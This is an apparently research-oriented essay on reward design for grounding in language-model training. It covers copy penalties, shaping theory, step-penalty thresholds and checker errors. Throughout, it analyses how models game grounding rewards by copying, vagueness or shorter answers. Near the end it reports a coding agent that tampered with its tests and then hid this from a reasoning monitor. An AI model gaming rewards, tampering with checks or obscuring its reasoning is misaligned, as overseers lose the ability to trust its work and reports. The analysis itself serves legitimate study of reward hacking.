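Fang and colleagues measured copying by sliding a window of ten tokens along the reasoning and counting the share of windows that also occur in the prompt. On arithmetic problems hidden in 64,000 tokens of text, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 55 to 64 percent of the problems when this share was below 0.4. Above that, accuracy fell to 11 percent and then to zero, while the reasoning grew from about 21,000 to over 58,000 tokens. Correct attempts copied more of the evidence needed for the solution and less of everything else. This is a correlation, but it held when they compared problems that need a similar number of steps.

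They turned this into a reward called GEAR:

R = (1 if the answer is correct) + αK − βD

K is the share of three-token windows that match the key evidence, and D is the share that match the rest of the prompt (the distractors). The standard weights are α = 0.1 for K and β = 0.3 for D. If 20 percent of the windows match key evidence and 30 percent match distractors, K adds 0.02 and D subtracts 0.09. Since K can't exceed 1, copying key evidence adds at most 0.1, much less than a correct answer adds.

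Fang and colleagues tested several weights on Qwen3.5-9B, using a variant of GRPO. The scores are averages over four benchmarks:

| α (key evidence) | β (distractors) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 73.4 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 72.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 78.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 78.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 81.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 80.5 |

Rewarding overlap with key evidence and penalising distractors each made the model worse, when used alone, than training on correctness only. The reward alone led to longer reasoning. On one retrieval benchmark, it increased a larger model's reasoning from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens, while using both terms reduced it to 2,066. The penalty alone probably discouraged the model from using the document at all.

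This experiment varies the relative size of two penalties, which most experiments on grounding rewards do not. The two settings with equal weights scored almost the same, although one used weights three times as large, and both were within 0.1 points of training on correctness alone. The best setting penalised copying irrelevant text three times as heavily as failing to use relevant text. The usual preference is to penalise under-grounding more, but the two designs are not directly comparable because in GEAR, a model that ignores the evidence usually also loses the full point for a correct answer. The experiment also compared the weights on the same benchmarks as the main results, which may make the chosen weights look better than they are.

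GEAR requires a record of which text is relevant. Synthetic tasks provide this automatically. For ordinary documents, Fang and colleagues had a language model write a question from one to three chosen chunks and treated everything else as a distractor. If another part of the document also helps to answer the question, the reward penalises the model being trained for using it. The reward covers only the reasoning, so it does not discourage a model from pasting text into its final answer.

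### Training a model to copy on purpose

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) also drew on RAGTruth but proposed the opposite remedy, that models should copy more. They noticed that the models that copied more in that dataset had fewer unsupported passages in their answers.

Long and colleagues generated several answers to each of 365 questions, some in the model's own words and some assembled mainly from source sentences. They filtered out answers with poor support, little copying, low relevance or awkward language. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the best high-copying answer over the alternatives. Where the correct answer was known, they added it to the end of the preferred response and added wrong answers to some of the rejected ones.

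The trained models followed their passages much more closely. FaithEval includes questions whose passages contradict common knowledge, and a model is correct if it gives the passage's answer. Llama-3-8B trained with the new method scored 92.8 percent on these questions, compared with 80.2 percent for the best competing method. The comparison favours the new method because 241 of its 365 training questions came from the same dataset, though the test excluded them. The margin was smaller on single-step questions from ConFiQA, which the model had not trained on. It scored 83.6 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for the best competing method that had not trained on ConFiQA.

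The high-copying examples and the final answers added to the training examples both contributed to the gain in accuracy. When Long and colleagues left out the final answers, accuracy often dropped almost to the untrained level. Models trained without the high-copying examples also did worse than models trained with the full method.

The method works best when the source states the answer outright. On medical questions where experts had agreed from the start, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 76.8 to 84.6 percent. Where the experts had first disagreed, it fell from 46.4 to 44.9 percent. A model can also copy more from its source but pick out the right information less often. A competing method copied about 99 percent of its words but found the right information in only 17.9 percent of the FaithEval questions, while the trained Llama-3-8B copied 84 percent and found it in 37.2 percent. High scores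 on FaithEval also mean that the model repeats false statements when its source contains them, a risk the paper acknowledges.

These results are compatible with those of Pham and colleagues. Both teams found that copied text is better supported. Long and colleagues tested whether the model reached a particular answer, so pasting irrelevant sentences would not have helped it. Plain GRPO on the support share did not check for an answer, and the model copied text that often lacked what the question asked for.

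### Saying less to stay fully supported

A model can also reduce its risk of a penalty by making fewer claims. The incentive is strongest when a single unsupported sentence eliminates the whole reward. If each sentence independently has a 95 percent chance of being supported, a five-sentence answer is fully supported 77 percent of the time and a twenty-sentence answer only 36 percent.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two models with such a reward, which is 1 if no sentence is unsupported and 0 otherwise. They also wrote a rubric for each question, listing the points that a full answer should cover. Covering the required points earns up to 0.8, and optional points add at most 0.2 once the required ones are complete. The combined reward weights full support at 0.5, rubric coverage at 0.4 and winning a comparison with the untrained model's answer at 0.1.

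| Model | Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| | Full support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| | Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| | Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| | Full support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| | Rubric only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |
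| | Combined | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

The reward for full support roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but a rough calculation suggests that much of this gain came from shorter answers. Before training, the DeepSeek model's answers averaged 19.4 factual sentences and 20.6 percent of them were fully supported, which is what we would expect if each sentence independently had a 92 percent chance of being supported. With the same chance per sentence, about 50 percent of answers with 8.6 factual sentences, the average after training, would be fully supported. That is very close to the share training achieved. For Qwen3-4B, the same calculation predicts 32 percent, which accounts for a little over half of its gain. These figures are averages over four benchmarks, and errors within an answer are unlikely to be independent, so the calculation gives only a rough size for the effect.

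In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shortened so quickly that Wang and colleagues relied on a fixed penalty for responses too short to judge. This shortening resembles the collapse into abstention, except that the model still gives some kind of answer.

Rewarding models for making more claims did less to fix the problem than rewarding them for making the right ones. One variant added 0.1 × ln(1 + F) to the reward, where F is the number of supported sentences, plus a small bonus for winning the comparison. Going from 10 to 20 supported sentences raises the logarithmic term by only 0.065, while one unsupported sentence lowers the reward by a full point. The DeepSeek model trained this way still wrote only 8.9 factual sentences per answer and covered 0.223 of the rubric.

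The combined reward improved support and coverage in both models, though it doesn't entirely remove the incentive. A fully supported answer that covers nothing on the checklist earns at least 0.5. An answer that covers everything but includes one unsupported sentence earns 0.4, or 0.5 if it also wins the comparison.

Citation scores can reward omission in the same way. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the sentences they accompany. For an answer without citations, this is zero divided by zero, so the scoring program has to supply a value. If it returns 1, a model can earn a perfect score by deleting every citation. If it returns 0, deleting them all no longer works, but the model can still keep one safe citation and drop the rest, unless the reward also counts uncited claims.

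### What an over-grounding penalty must cover

A penalty for over-grounding has to measure copying directly, which the upper limit in the invented band does not do. That limit gives the same penalty to the pasted passage, the careful explanation and the empty sentence "The city shut the bridge". Only the main reward for a correct answer separates the empty sentence from the other two.

The formula for the support share also limits how unequal the penalties can be. If an unsupported sentence carries a penalty of 1 and a copied one carries a penalty of λ, copying stops lowering the average penalty when λ reaches s_c − s_a. To remove the incentive to copy, the penalty ratio therefore can't exceed 1/(s_c − s_a), or 6.7 in the example with rates of 0.95 and 0.80. For Qwen3.5-9B, the measured rates give a limit of 9 on ASQA and 4.8 on ELI5, so a ratio between the two would remove the incentive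 on ASQA but not on ELI5.

Within a single answer, the model can choose which sentences to copy. It gains by copying whenever the chance that its own wording is supported is below s_c − λ, which is 0.80 in the example if λ is 0.15. Readers may want it to copy a sentence that is hard to paraphrase safely. A larger penalty λ makes the model paraphrase in riskier cases, so λ should depend on how much the task values original wording. It should also depend on what the model copies, since repeating the clause that answers a lawyer's question is different from repeating the page around it.

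A copy penalty works only if empty answers and refusals don't score better than substantive answers. Neither is over-grounding, but the penalty makes both more rewarding by comparison. The reward therefore needs a term for what the answer should contain, such as a correct answer or a list of required points. A refusal should also score lower than a grounded answer when the passages answer the question, and higher than an invented answer when they don't. Neither the copy penalty nor ASC ensures this.

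## Does a grounding penalty change what the model is trained to do?

A penalty on the grounding of a finished answer can change which answers are best, as well as how quickly the model learns to write them. Shaping terms were originally expected to help a learner find the same best policy faster. (A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. In language model training, the model is the policy.) That expectation holds for one family of shaping terms, which does not include this kind of penalty.

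Designers use shaping because the main reward often comes too rarely to learn from. A program that starts by acting at random may almost never reach a distant goal, so it gets little information about which steps helped. A small reward for progress gives it some of that information earlier.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

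Suppose, for example, that the program receives a reward of 0.01 for each step towards the goal, nothing for each step away, and 1 for reaching the goal. A lap with ten steps in each direction earns 0.10, so ten laps earn as much as reaching the goal, and the program can go on circling. If each step away instead subtracts 0.01, the lap earns 10 × 0.01 − 10 × 0.01 = 0, so the program gains nothing by circling.

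### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Moving from s to the next state s′ then earns the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the bicycle, with γ = 1, the potential could be −0.01 times the number of steps left to the goal. Each step closer then earns 0.01 and each step back costs 0.01.

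According to the theorem, every policy that is best with this shaping is also best without it, and the reverse. Adding up the shaping rewards shows why. If an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whichever route the learner took. Adding the same amount to every route can't change how they rank. As Klassen notes, the shaping therefore preserves near-best policies too.

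A second proof, also in the slides, covers tasks with no fixed end. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return after taking action a in state s. If R is the reward for that step and E means the average over possible next states,

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

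Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This has the same form as the first equation, with R + F as the reward and Q − Φ in place of Q. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the best action is the same in both tasks.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one whose initial Q-value estimates include the potentials. The shaping is in effect a first guess. It helps if it is accurate, and experience can correct it if it isn't.

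Ng and colleagues also show that any other form of added reward can make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the task.

### Applying the rule to a finished answer

In Yang and colleagues' formulation for language models, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each action adds a token. The discount factor is commonly 1. In that case, if the potential Φ is zero at the end of the answer, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(prompt). This total can vary by prompt but is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

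The potential has to be zero at the end, or at least the same for all answers. Otherwise the designer could set it to any score of the finished text, so the total could favour any answer and the guarantee would be meaningless.

Take two answers about the footbridge, the one that invents road salt and the careful explanation. Suppose the potential is 0.2 times the support share of the sentences written so far, and zero before the first sentence:

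| Point in the answer | Road-salt answer: potential | Shaping reward | Careful explanation: potential | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first sentence | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| After the second sentence | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| End of the answer | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total | | 0 | | 0 |

The invented sentence incurs a penalty of 0.1 when it appears, which could help an algorithm that assigns credit sentence by sentence. But the two answers end with the same total reward.

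Standard GRPO can't use even the early signal, because it uses only one total reward per answer. All answers in a group share a prompt, so they all receive the same −Φ(prompt), which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Under standard GRPO, a shaping term therefore either has no effect or isn't covered by the guarantee. A penalty of 0.3 for a low grounding score isn't covered, because it can differ between answers to the same prompt.

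### Fault or purpose

A penalty outside the guarantee doesn't necessarily change the best policy. The invented band deducts at most 0.3 from a correct answer worth 1, so the worst correct answer scores 0.7 and the best wrong one scores 0. If a model could always write a correct answer inside the band, doing so would be best with or without the penalties. The penalties would only affect which of several correct answers scores highest.

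Real models often have to choose between approaches that sometimes fail. Suppose the retrieved passages are out of date. Answering from memory gives the right answer 80 percent of the time but a grounding score below 0.5, while relying on the passages gives the right answer 60 percent of the time and a score inside the band. Without the penalty, memory earns 0.8 on average and the passages earn 0.6. With it, memory earns 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the passages still earn 0.6. The penalty for scoring below the band makes it worth giving up as much as 30 percentage points of accuracy to stay inside, and the penalty for scoring above it makes it worth giving up as much as 10.

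The designer of a legal research tool may want that exchange if readers check every claim against the documents. The penalty is then part of the objective, and the designer has to justify its size by the harm that ungrounded claims do. If the penalty is only there to help the model find correct answers, the same exchange is a fault. One way to tell which case applies is to ask whether the designer would keep the penalty for a model that had nothing left to learn.

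Terms meant only as guidance can help or hurt in practice, as Fang and colleagues found when they tested two copying terms. Those results reflect how training went as well as which policy was best, so no one would have predicted them from theory alone.

### A weaker guarantee for correct answers

Some designers settle for a weaker promise. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, add a bonus for maths solutions that resemble an expert's. Ordinary GRPO gives every correct solution the same reward, however good its reasoning. Their method computes a vector for each correct solution from the gradient at the model's output layer, which indicates how the model's internal activity would have to change to make that solution more probable. It does the same for the expert's worked solution and takes the cosine similarity, b, which is 1 when the two vectors point the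 same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The reward is

correct: 1 + 0.5 × max(0, b − b̄) + p

wrong: p

where b̄ is the average similarity of the correct solutions in the group, and p is zero or a small penalty for bad formatting.

Zheng and colleagues prove that, leaving p aside, a correct solution never earns less than 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. They call this safe reward shaping. It rules out the worst outcome, in which a wrong solution outscores a correct one by imitating the expert's style. But the proof compares individual solutions and doesn't show that the best policy stays the same.

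A less accurate method can still receive a higher average reward. On six training problems that the model solved by different methods, correct solutions using the expert's method had an average similarity of 0.45, and the others 0.13. In a group split evenly between the two, the average is 0.29, so solutions using the expert's method receive a bonus of 0.5 × (0.45 − 0.29) = 0.08. If that method works 75 percent of the time and the alternative 80 percent, the expert's method has an average reward of 0.75 × 1.08 = 0.81 and the alternative 0.80. The bonus shrinks as more solutions in the group use the expert's method, which limits this effect.

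Group normalisation can also make correct solutions that differ from the expert's less probable, even though they lose no reward. If all four solutions in a group are correct and two get the bonus, the rewards are 1.08, 1.08, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then lowers the probability of the two solutions without the bonus. If there were no bonus, all four advantages would be zero.

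The bonus did change what the model learned. Over training, the average similarity among correct solutions rose from 0.10 to 0.42. Accuracy also improved on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition (AIME). The 8-billion-parameter model's first-attempt score, averaged over ten training runs, was 9.2 percent with the bonus, compared with 8.0 percent with ordinary GRPO. The share of problems it solved in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 33.8 to 36.5 percent. In this case, the changed objective and the original one were largely aligned. That alignment is less certain with a grounding penalty, because a claim can be correct without support.

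### When the main reward is rare

Even a small side reward can dominate on questions that the model seldom gets right. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, derive this for format rewards, which give partial credit to a wrong answer that follows the required layout. Let a correct answer earn α, a wrong answer in the right format β, and anything else δ. Every correct answer is also in the right format, so the reward is the sum of three parts:

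(α − β) × (1 if correct) + (β − δ) × (1 if in the right format) + δ

The last part is constant, so it has no effect. Of the other two, one favours reasoning that leads to correct answers, weighted by (α − β) times the probability of a correct answer. The other favours reasoning that leads to the right format, weighted by (β − δ) times the probability of that format.

Suppose α = 1, β = 0.1 and δ = 0, and the model uses the right format 60 percent of the time. On a question it gets right half the time, the weights are 0.45 for correctness and 0.06 for format. On a question it gets right 2 percent of the time, the weights are 0.018 and 0.06, so format counts more than three times as much as correctness. The pull toward the right format fades only when every line of reasoning leads to that format equally often.

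Zhou and colleagues point out that only the gaps α − β and β − δ matter. A negative β would make a wrong answer lose reward whatever its format, but it therefore helps only if it shrinks β − δ, the gap between a well-formatted wrong answer and a badly formatted one, relative to α − β, the gap between a right answer and a wrong one.

A grounding penalty added to a reward for correctness creates the same imbalance. If the model gets a question right 2 percent of the time, all eight answers in a group will be wrong 85 percent of the time. In such a group, the grounding penalties determine all the advantages, so the model learns only to write wrong answers with better grounding scores, which it can easily do by copying or being vague.

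One solution is to reward grounding only in correct answers, as Zheng and colleagues do with similarity to the expert. In their experiments, training on similarity without the reward for correctness gave much worse results than ordinary GRPO. Under this rule, the model learns nothing about grounding from a group of wrong answers, so it can't learn shortcuts there, but it also can't learn to stop inventing things on the questions that are hardest for it. A wrong answer that faithfully reports a mistaken passage gets the same reward as one the model made up, although a reader who checks the source is much more likely to trace the first error.

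## What does a step penalty encourage at its threshold?

A step penalty rewards an improvement in grounding only if it moves the answer across the threshold. The invented band deducts 0.3 for a grounding score below 0.5, 0.1 for a score above 0.9, and nothing in between. An answer gains 0.3 by improving from 0.49 to 0.50, but nothing by improving from 0.10 to 0.45 or from 0.55 to 0.85.

### Where a step has an effect

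A model can't control its score exactly, because its answers to a question vary. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve around an average m with standard deviation σ = 0.1. This is roughly the standard deviation of the support share in 20-sentence answers if each sentence has an independent 70 percent chance of passing. For five-sentence answers, σ is about 0.2.

Raising the average then moves some answers across a threshold, and the gain depends on how many answers are close to it. If φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z standard deviations from its centre, the average reward rises at a rate of

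(0.3/σ) × φ((m − 0.5)/σ) − (0.1/σ) × φ((0.9 − m)/σ)

per unit of grounding. The last column of the table gives the share of groups of eight answers in which the penalties are not all the same.

| Average score | Answers below 0.5 | Gain per unit of grounding | Groups with different penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 97.7% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 84.1% | 0.73 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 1.20 | 99% |
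| 0.6 | 15.9% | 0.72 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 2.3% | 0.11 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.1% | −0.23 | 75% |

The incentive to improve is about 90 times stronger at an average of 0.5 than at 0.2, where the model has much more to fix. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing about grounding from a group whose answers all receive the same penalty. *COPO* (2025) describes the same problem with right-or-wrong rewards when a question becomes too easy or too hard for the model. With a step penalty, the problem occurs when answers are far below the threshold (too hard) or well inside the band (too easy).

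One remedy is to start with a threshold that the model can reach and move it gradually toward the final target. *The Halt Vector* (2026) recommends this for budgets on the length of a model's reasoning, because starting at the final target gives only a weak signal.

### When another reward favours less grounding

A model usually earns other rewards too, and some may favour less grounding. Suppose a style reward favours vivid details that the passages don't contain, and pays 0.5 per unit of grounding given up. A fully grounded answer earns nothing from it and a fully ungrounded one earns 0.5. Without any noise in the scores, the totals are:

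| Grounding score | Style reward | Total with a penalty of 0.3 | Total with a penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | **0.25** | 0.25 |
| 0.49 | 0.255 | −0.045 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | **0.30** |

With a penalty of 0.3, the best grounding score for the model is exactly 0.5, the lowest that avoids the penalty. With a penalty of 0.2, the best score is 0. Once the model has incurred the penalty, lowering the score further doesn't increase it, so the model does best to go all the way to 0. No penalty size makes a score between 0 and 0.5, such as 0.3, the best choice.

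At a threshold L, the model gets a reward of 0.5(1 − L) if its grounding score stays at L, and 0.5 minus the penalty if the score drops to zero. For staying at L to give the higher reward, the penalty must exceed 0.5L, which is 0.25 for a threshold of 0.5 and 0.35 for a threshold of 0.7. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 while leaving the penalty at 0.3 would therefore move the grounding score with the highest reward from 0.5 to 0.

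Noise makes staying more expensive. If the scores vary with σ = 0.1 and the average is exactly 0.5, half of the answers incur the penalty. The model does better with a margin above the threshold, even though the margin costs it some style reward. Its best average is where the two effects of a small increase cancel:

(a/σ) × φ((m − 0.5)/σ) = 0.5

where a is the penalty. For a = 0.3, this gives m = 0.63. About 9 percent of the answers still fall below 0.5, and the total averages 0.156, less than the 0.20 available at a grounding score of zero. A penalty of 0.3 is therefore no longer enough. At a = 0.35, the best average is 0.64 and the total is 0.151, just above the 0.150 at zero. So noise raises the necessary penalty from 0.25 to about 0.35. Most of the difference pays for the margin, and the rest covers the answers that fall below the threshold anyway. (The penalty above 0.9 changes these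 totals by less than 0.001.)

Where the model starts also matters if training moves its average gradually. With a penalty of 0.35, the gain from more grounding exceeds the 0.5 from the style reward only while the average is between 0.36 and 0.64. A model that starts at 0.7 drifts down to 0.64 and stays there. A model that starts at 0.3 drifts down to zero, although it would earn slightly more at 0.64. Even a penalty of 3 lowers the bottom of this range only to 0.25, so a model that starts below that would still drift to zero. With a penalty of 0.3, zero earns more, but a model that starts at 0.7 could still settle at 0.63.

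*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) finds a similar dependence on current ability when a model must choose between a sure reward b and a larger reward r that it earns with probability p. The outcome depends on whether pr exceeds b. Because p changes during training, pr can exceed b for the trained model even if it didn't at the start.

### Small changes in reward can switch the best policy

In the example without noise, raising the penalty from 0.249 to 0.251 makes the best score jump from zero to 0.5, while the highest available reward falls only from 0.251 to 0.250.

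Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that this can happen whenever two actions tie for best. Let Q be the highest return the model can expect after an action. If no reward changes by more than ε, no Q changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the value of the best policy can't jump. But if two actions tie for the highest Q, raising the Q of one by any amount makes it the only best action. Xu works backwards to a reward that produces the altered Q, and shows that it differs from the original reward by at most (1 + γ) times the amount added. An arbitrarily small change in reward can therefore change which action is best. If a policy divides its probability equally among k tied actions, the switch moves (k − 1)/k of the probability, which is half for two actions and 90 percent for ten.

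Xu explicitly attributes the instability to ties, not to jumps in the reward, so this result does not prove that step penalties are unstable. A smooth reward can also produce ties. If the reward adds 0.5 per unit of grounding and the style reward adds 0.5 per unit of grounding given up, every grounding score gives the same total reward, and a slight change to either rate moves the best score to 0 or 1.

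Steps create many ties because they give the same reward to a wide range of outputs. Xu makes this point about right-or-wrong rewards, and it applies just as much to the band, where all scores from 0.5 to 0.9 are equally good. Without noise, a style reward of 0.001 per unit, which the designer might consider too small to matter, would be enough to make 0.5 the only best score.

Adding a reward for randomness, called entropy regularisation, removes the jump. If this reward has weight α, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α). Xu proves that the policy then changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in reward, although this guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1, the usual value for language models. Suppose the model can only stay at 0.5 or drop to zero, and α is 0.05. It stays 45 percent of the time with a penalty of 0.24 and 55 percent with a penalty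 of 0.26. But it still drops to zero 27 percent of the time with a penalty of 0.3, where staying is clearly better.

The theorem describes the best policy for a given reward, not the policy that training produces, and the experimental support is weaker. Xu trained a model with three reward models, for safety, human values and general quality, and trained another with a slightly different safety reward model. The two performed quite differently on several safety and values benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also made a large difference. If each version was trained only once, as the description suggests, ordinary variation between runs could explain some of these differences. Xu notes that noise in training also causes such variation.

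### The best average score inside a band

Without the style reward, only the two penalties determine where the model should be. Call the lower threshold L, the upper threshold U, the penalty below the band a and the penalty above it b. A small increase in the average saves (a/σ) × φ((m − L)/σ) at the lower threshold and costs (b/σ) × φ((U − m)/σ) at the upper one. At the best average, these are equal. Since φ(z) is proportional to e^(−z²/2), that means

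a × e^(−(m − L)²/2σ²) = b × e^(−(U − m)²/2σ²)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln(a/b) = [(m − L)² − (U − m)²] / 2σ²

The difference of squares is (U − L)(2m − L − U), so

m = (L + U)/2 + σ² ln(a/b)/(U − L)

The best average is the midpoint of the band plus a shift towards the smaller penalty. Multiplying both penalties by ten changes nothing, because only their ratio appears. For the invented band, L is 0.5, U is 0.9 and the midpoint is 0.70:

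| Penalty ratio a/b | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

The ratio of the two penalties hardly matters when there is little noise. At σ = 0.1, a 3:1 ratio moves the best average by less than 0.03. A model averaging 0.70 loses 0.0091 per answer to the two penalties, and one averaging 0.73 loses 0.0077. In practice, almost any other reward would outweigh that 0.0014 difference.

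The thresholds have a much larger effect than the penalty ratio. At σ = 0.1, raising L from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the best average from 0.73 to 0.79. Achieving the same by changing only the penalties would require a ratio of about 32. Choosing L carefully, rather than defaulting to a round number like 0.5, therefore matters more than choosing between ratios of 2 and 3. When penalties instead grow with the size of the error, the ratio is decisive because of the quantile rule.

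The ratio does matter for short answers, whose scores vary more. At σ = 0.2, a 3:1 ratio moves the best average to 0.81, and about a third of the answers then exceed 0.9. A narrow band strengthens the effect. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.85, the formula gives a best average of 0.90, which is above the band, so the model does best when about 60 percent of its answers incur the over-grounding penalty. These figures are rough because a bell curve this wide and centered this high would include scores above 1, which are impossible. The formula also assumes that the spread stays constant when the average changes. A model might instead learn to vary its scores less, which would avoid both penalties.

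### Passing because of the checker's mistakes

Some of the variation in scores comes from the checker's mistakes. The two commercial checkers that Hobbs and Hinson tested passed about 89 percent of supported claims and 33 percent of unsupported ones, so in an answer that scores 0.5, only about 30 percent of the claims are actually supported. A fully supported answer exceeds the upper threshold of 0.9 only when the checker makes fewer mistakes than usual.

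A designer could correct for this by moving the thresholds. But a second problem would remain, because the answers that just pass are not typical. Suppose the checker is right on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that the actual support in a model's answers averages 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An answer can then reach a measured score of 0.5 because it is better than usual, because the checker erred in its favour, or through some of each. For bell curves, the average actual support of answers with a measured score s is

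0.4 + (s − 0.4) × 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.1²)

At s = 0.5, this is 0.45. Half of the apparent improvement over the model's usual answer is checker error, and about three-quarters of the answers that just pass have actual support below 0.5. Similarly, when a school admits everyone who scores above a cut-off in a single exam, many of those who just make it were lucky that day.

Raising the threshold to 0.6 would bring the actual support of borderline answers up to 0.5 on average. However, only 8 percent of answers would pass, down from 24 percent, so more groups would contain no passing answer to learn from. The problem also depends on where the model starts. If the actual support of its answers averaged 0.6, those scored at 0.5 would have an average actual support of 0.55, which is higher than their score.

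Random errors would mostly slow training down, because nothing in the answer predicts them, so the model can't learn to cause them. Checkers also make systematic errors, which the model can learn to cause. If a checker tends to pass vague sentences, or unsupported sentences that reuse the source's wording, these features will be overrepresented among the answers that just pass, and training will make them more common. The support share also contains a step, because a sentence counts as supported once the checker's probability reaches 0.5. Rewording that moves the probability from 0.49 to 0.51 earns as much credit as real evidence would.

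Borderline cases are difficult for people as well. When two annotators labelled the reasoning steps that Ji and colleagues used to test their checker, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ji and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to steps near the boundary between irrelevant and insufficient evidence. Their checker achieved an F1 score of 72.0 on the 181 steps. (F1 combines the share of real gaps that it found with the share of its reports that were correct.)

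Xu describes an OpenAI experiment in which a coding agent could pass its tests by tampering with them. The researchers added a penalty whenever a monitor detected signs of tampering in the agent's written reasoning. The agent then solved more tasks honestly than it had without the penalty. In some cases it still tampered with tests, but its written reasoning now looked innocent, and the monitor almost never caught it. Xu interprets this as a jump between two strategies that earn similar rewards, but concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown. Selection is a simpler explanation, because tampering still earned full reward only when the monitor missed it.

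Checker errors can also reverse learning. *Honesty Is a Race* reports that a 2026 analysis of GRPO found this happens if and only if the checker passes bad answers more often than good ones. At 33 and 89 percent, the commercial checkers are far from that point. But the experiments in that analysis held the error rates fixed. A model that learns which unsupported sentences pass will write more of them, so the checker's error rate on the model's output rises during training even though the checker stays the same.

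### Do outputs gather at a threshold?

If a step penalty competes with another reward, the calculation predicts that scores will gather slightly above the threshold. The best evidence that this happens comes from people paying income tax in Pakistan, studied in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013). A notch is a jump in the total tax due. Pakistan taxed a person's entire income at the rate for their bracket, so earning one more rupee could raise the tax on all the rest. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, which includes the study as a chapter, gives the example of an income of 500,000 rupees, where one more rupee cost a self-employed person 12,500 rupees in tax and a wage earner 5,000.

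The study used about four million tax returns from 2006 to 2009. Kleven and Waseem estimated how incomes would have been distributed without a notch by fitting a smooth curve to incomes further from the threshold and extending it across the threshold. Far more people reported incomes just below each notch than the curve predicted, and fewer reported incomes just above it.

The thresholds were round numbers, which many self-employed people report anyway. Kleven and Waseem therefore separately analysed people who didn't report whole thousands, and compared the notches with similar round numbers that weren't tax thresholds. An earlier draft, *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012), reports that the excess below a threshold and the gap above it both disappeared after a 2008 reform removed the notch for wage earners. The reform also introduced points where only the tax rate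 on additional income rose, so the total tax didn't jump. Any gathering at these points was small and statistically insignificant.

In the range of incomes just above a notch, a person could work less, earn less and keep more money. About 90 percent of wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of self-employed people in these ranges stayed there. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to the difficulty of adjusting income and to people not knowing or noticing the rules. People with more experience of filing returns made the mistake less often. The invented reward has a similar range. With a style reward and a penalty of 0.2, any score between 0.1 and 0.5 earns less than a score of exactly 0.5.

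Another threshold in the same tax system was based on a share of income, so it is more like a grounding score. People who earned at least half of their income from self-employment paid the higher self-employed rates on all of it. Again, unusually many people reported a share just below 50 percent. Some people responded to these thresholds by changing what they reported, not what they earned. By comparing tax returns with the wages that employers reported, the 2012 draft estimates that about two-thirds of wage earners' response to the notches was real. A model can likewise pass a threshold by improving its grounding or by improving only its score.

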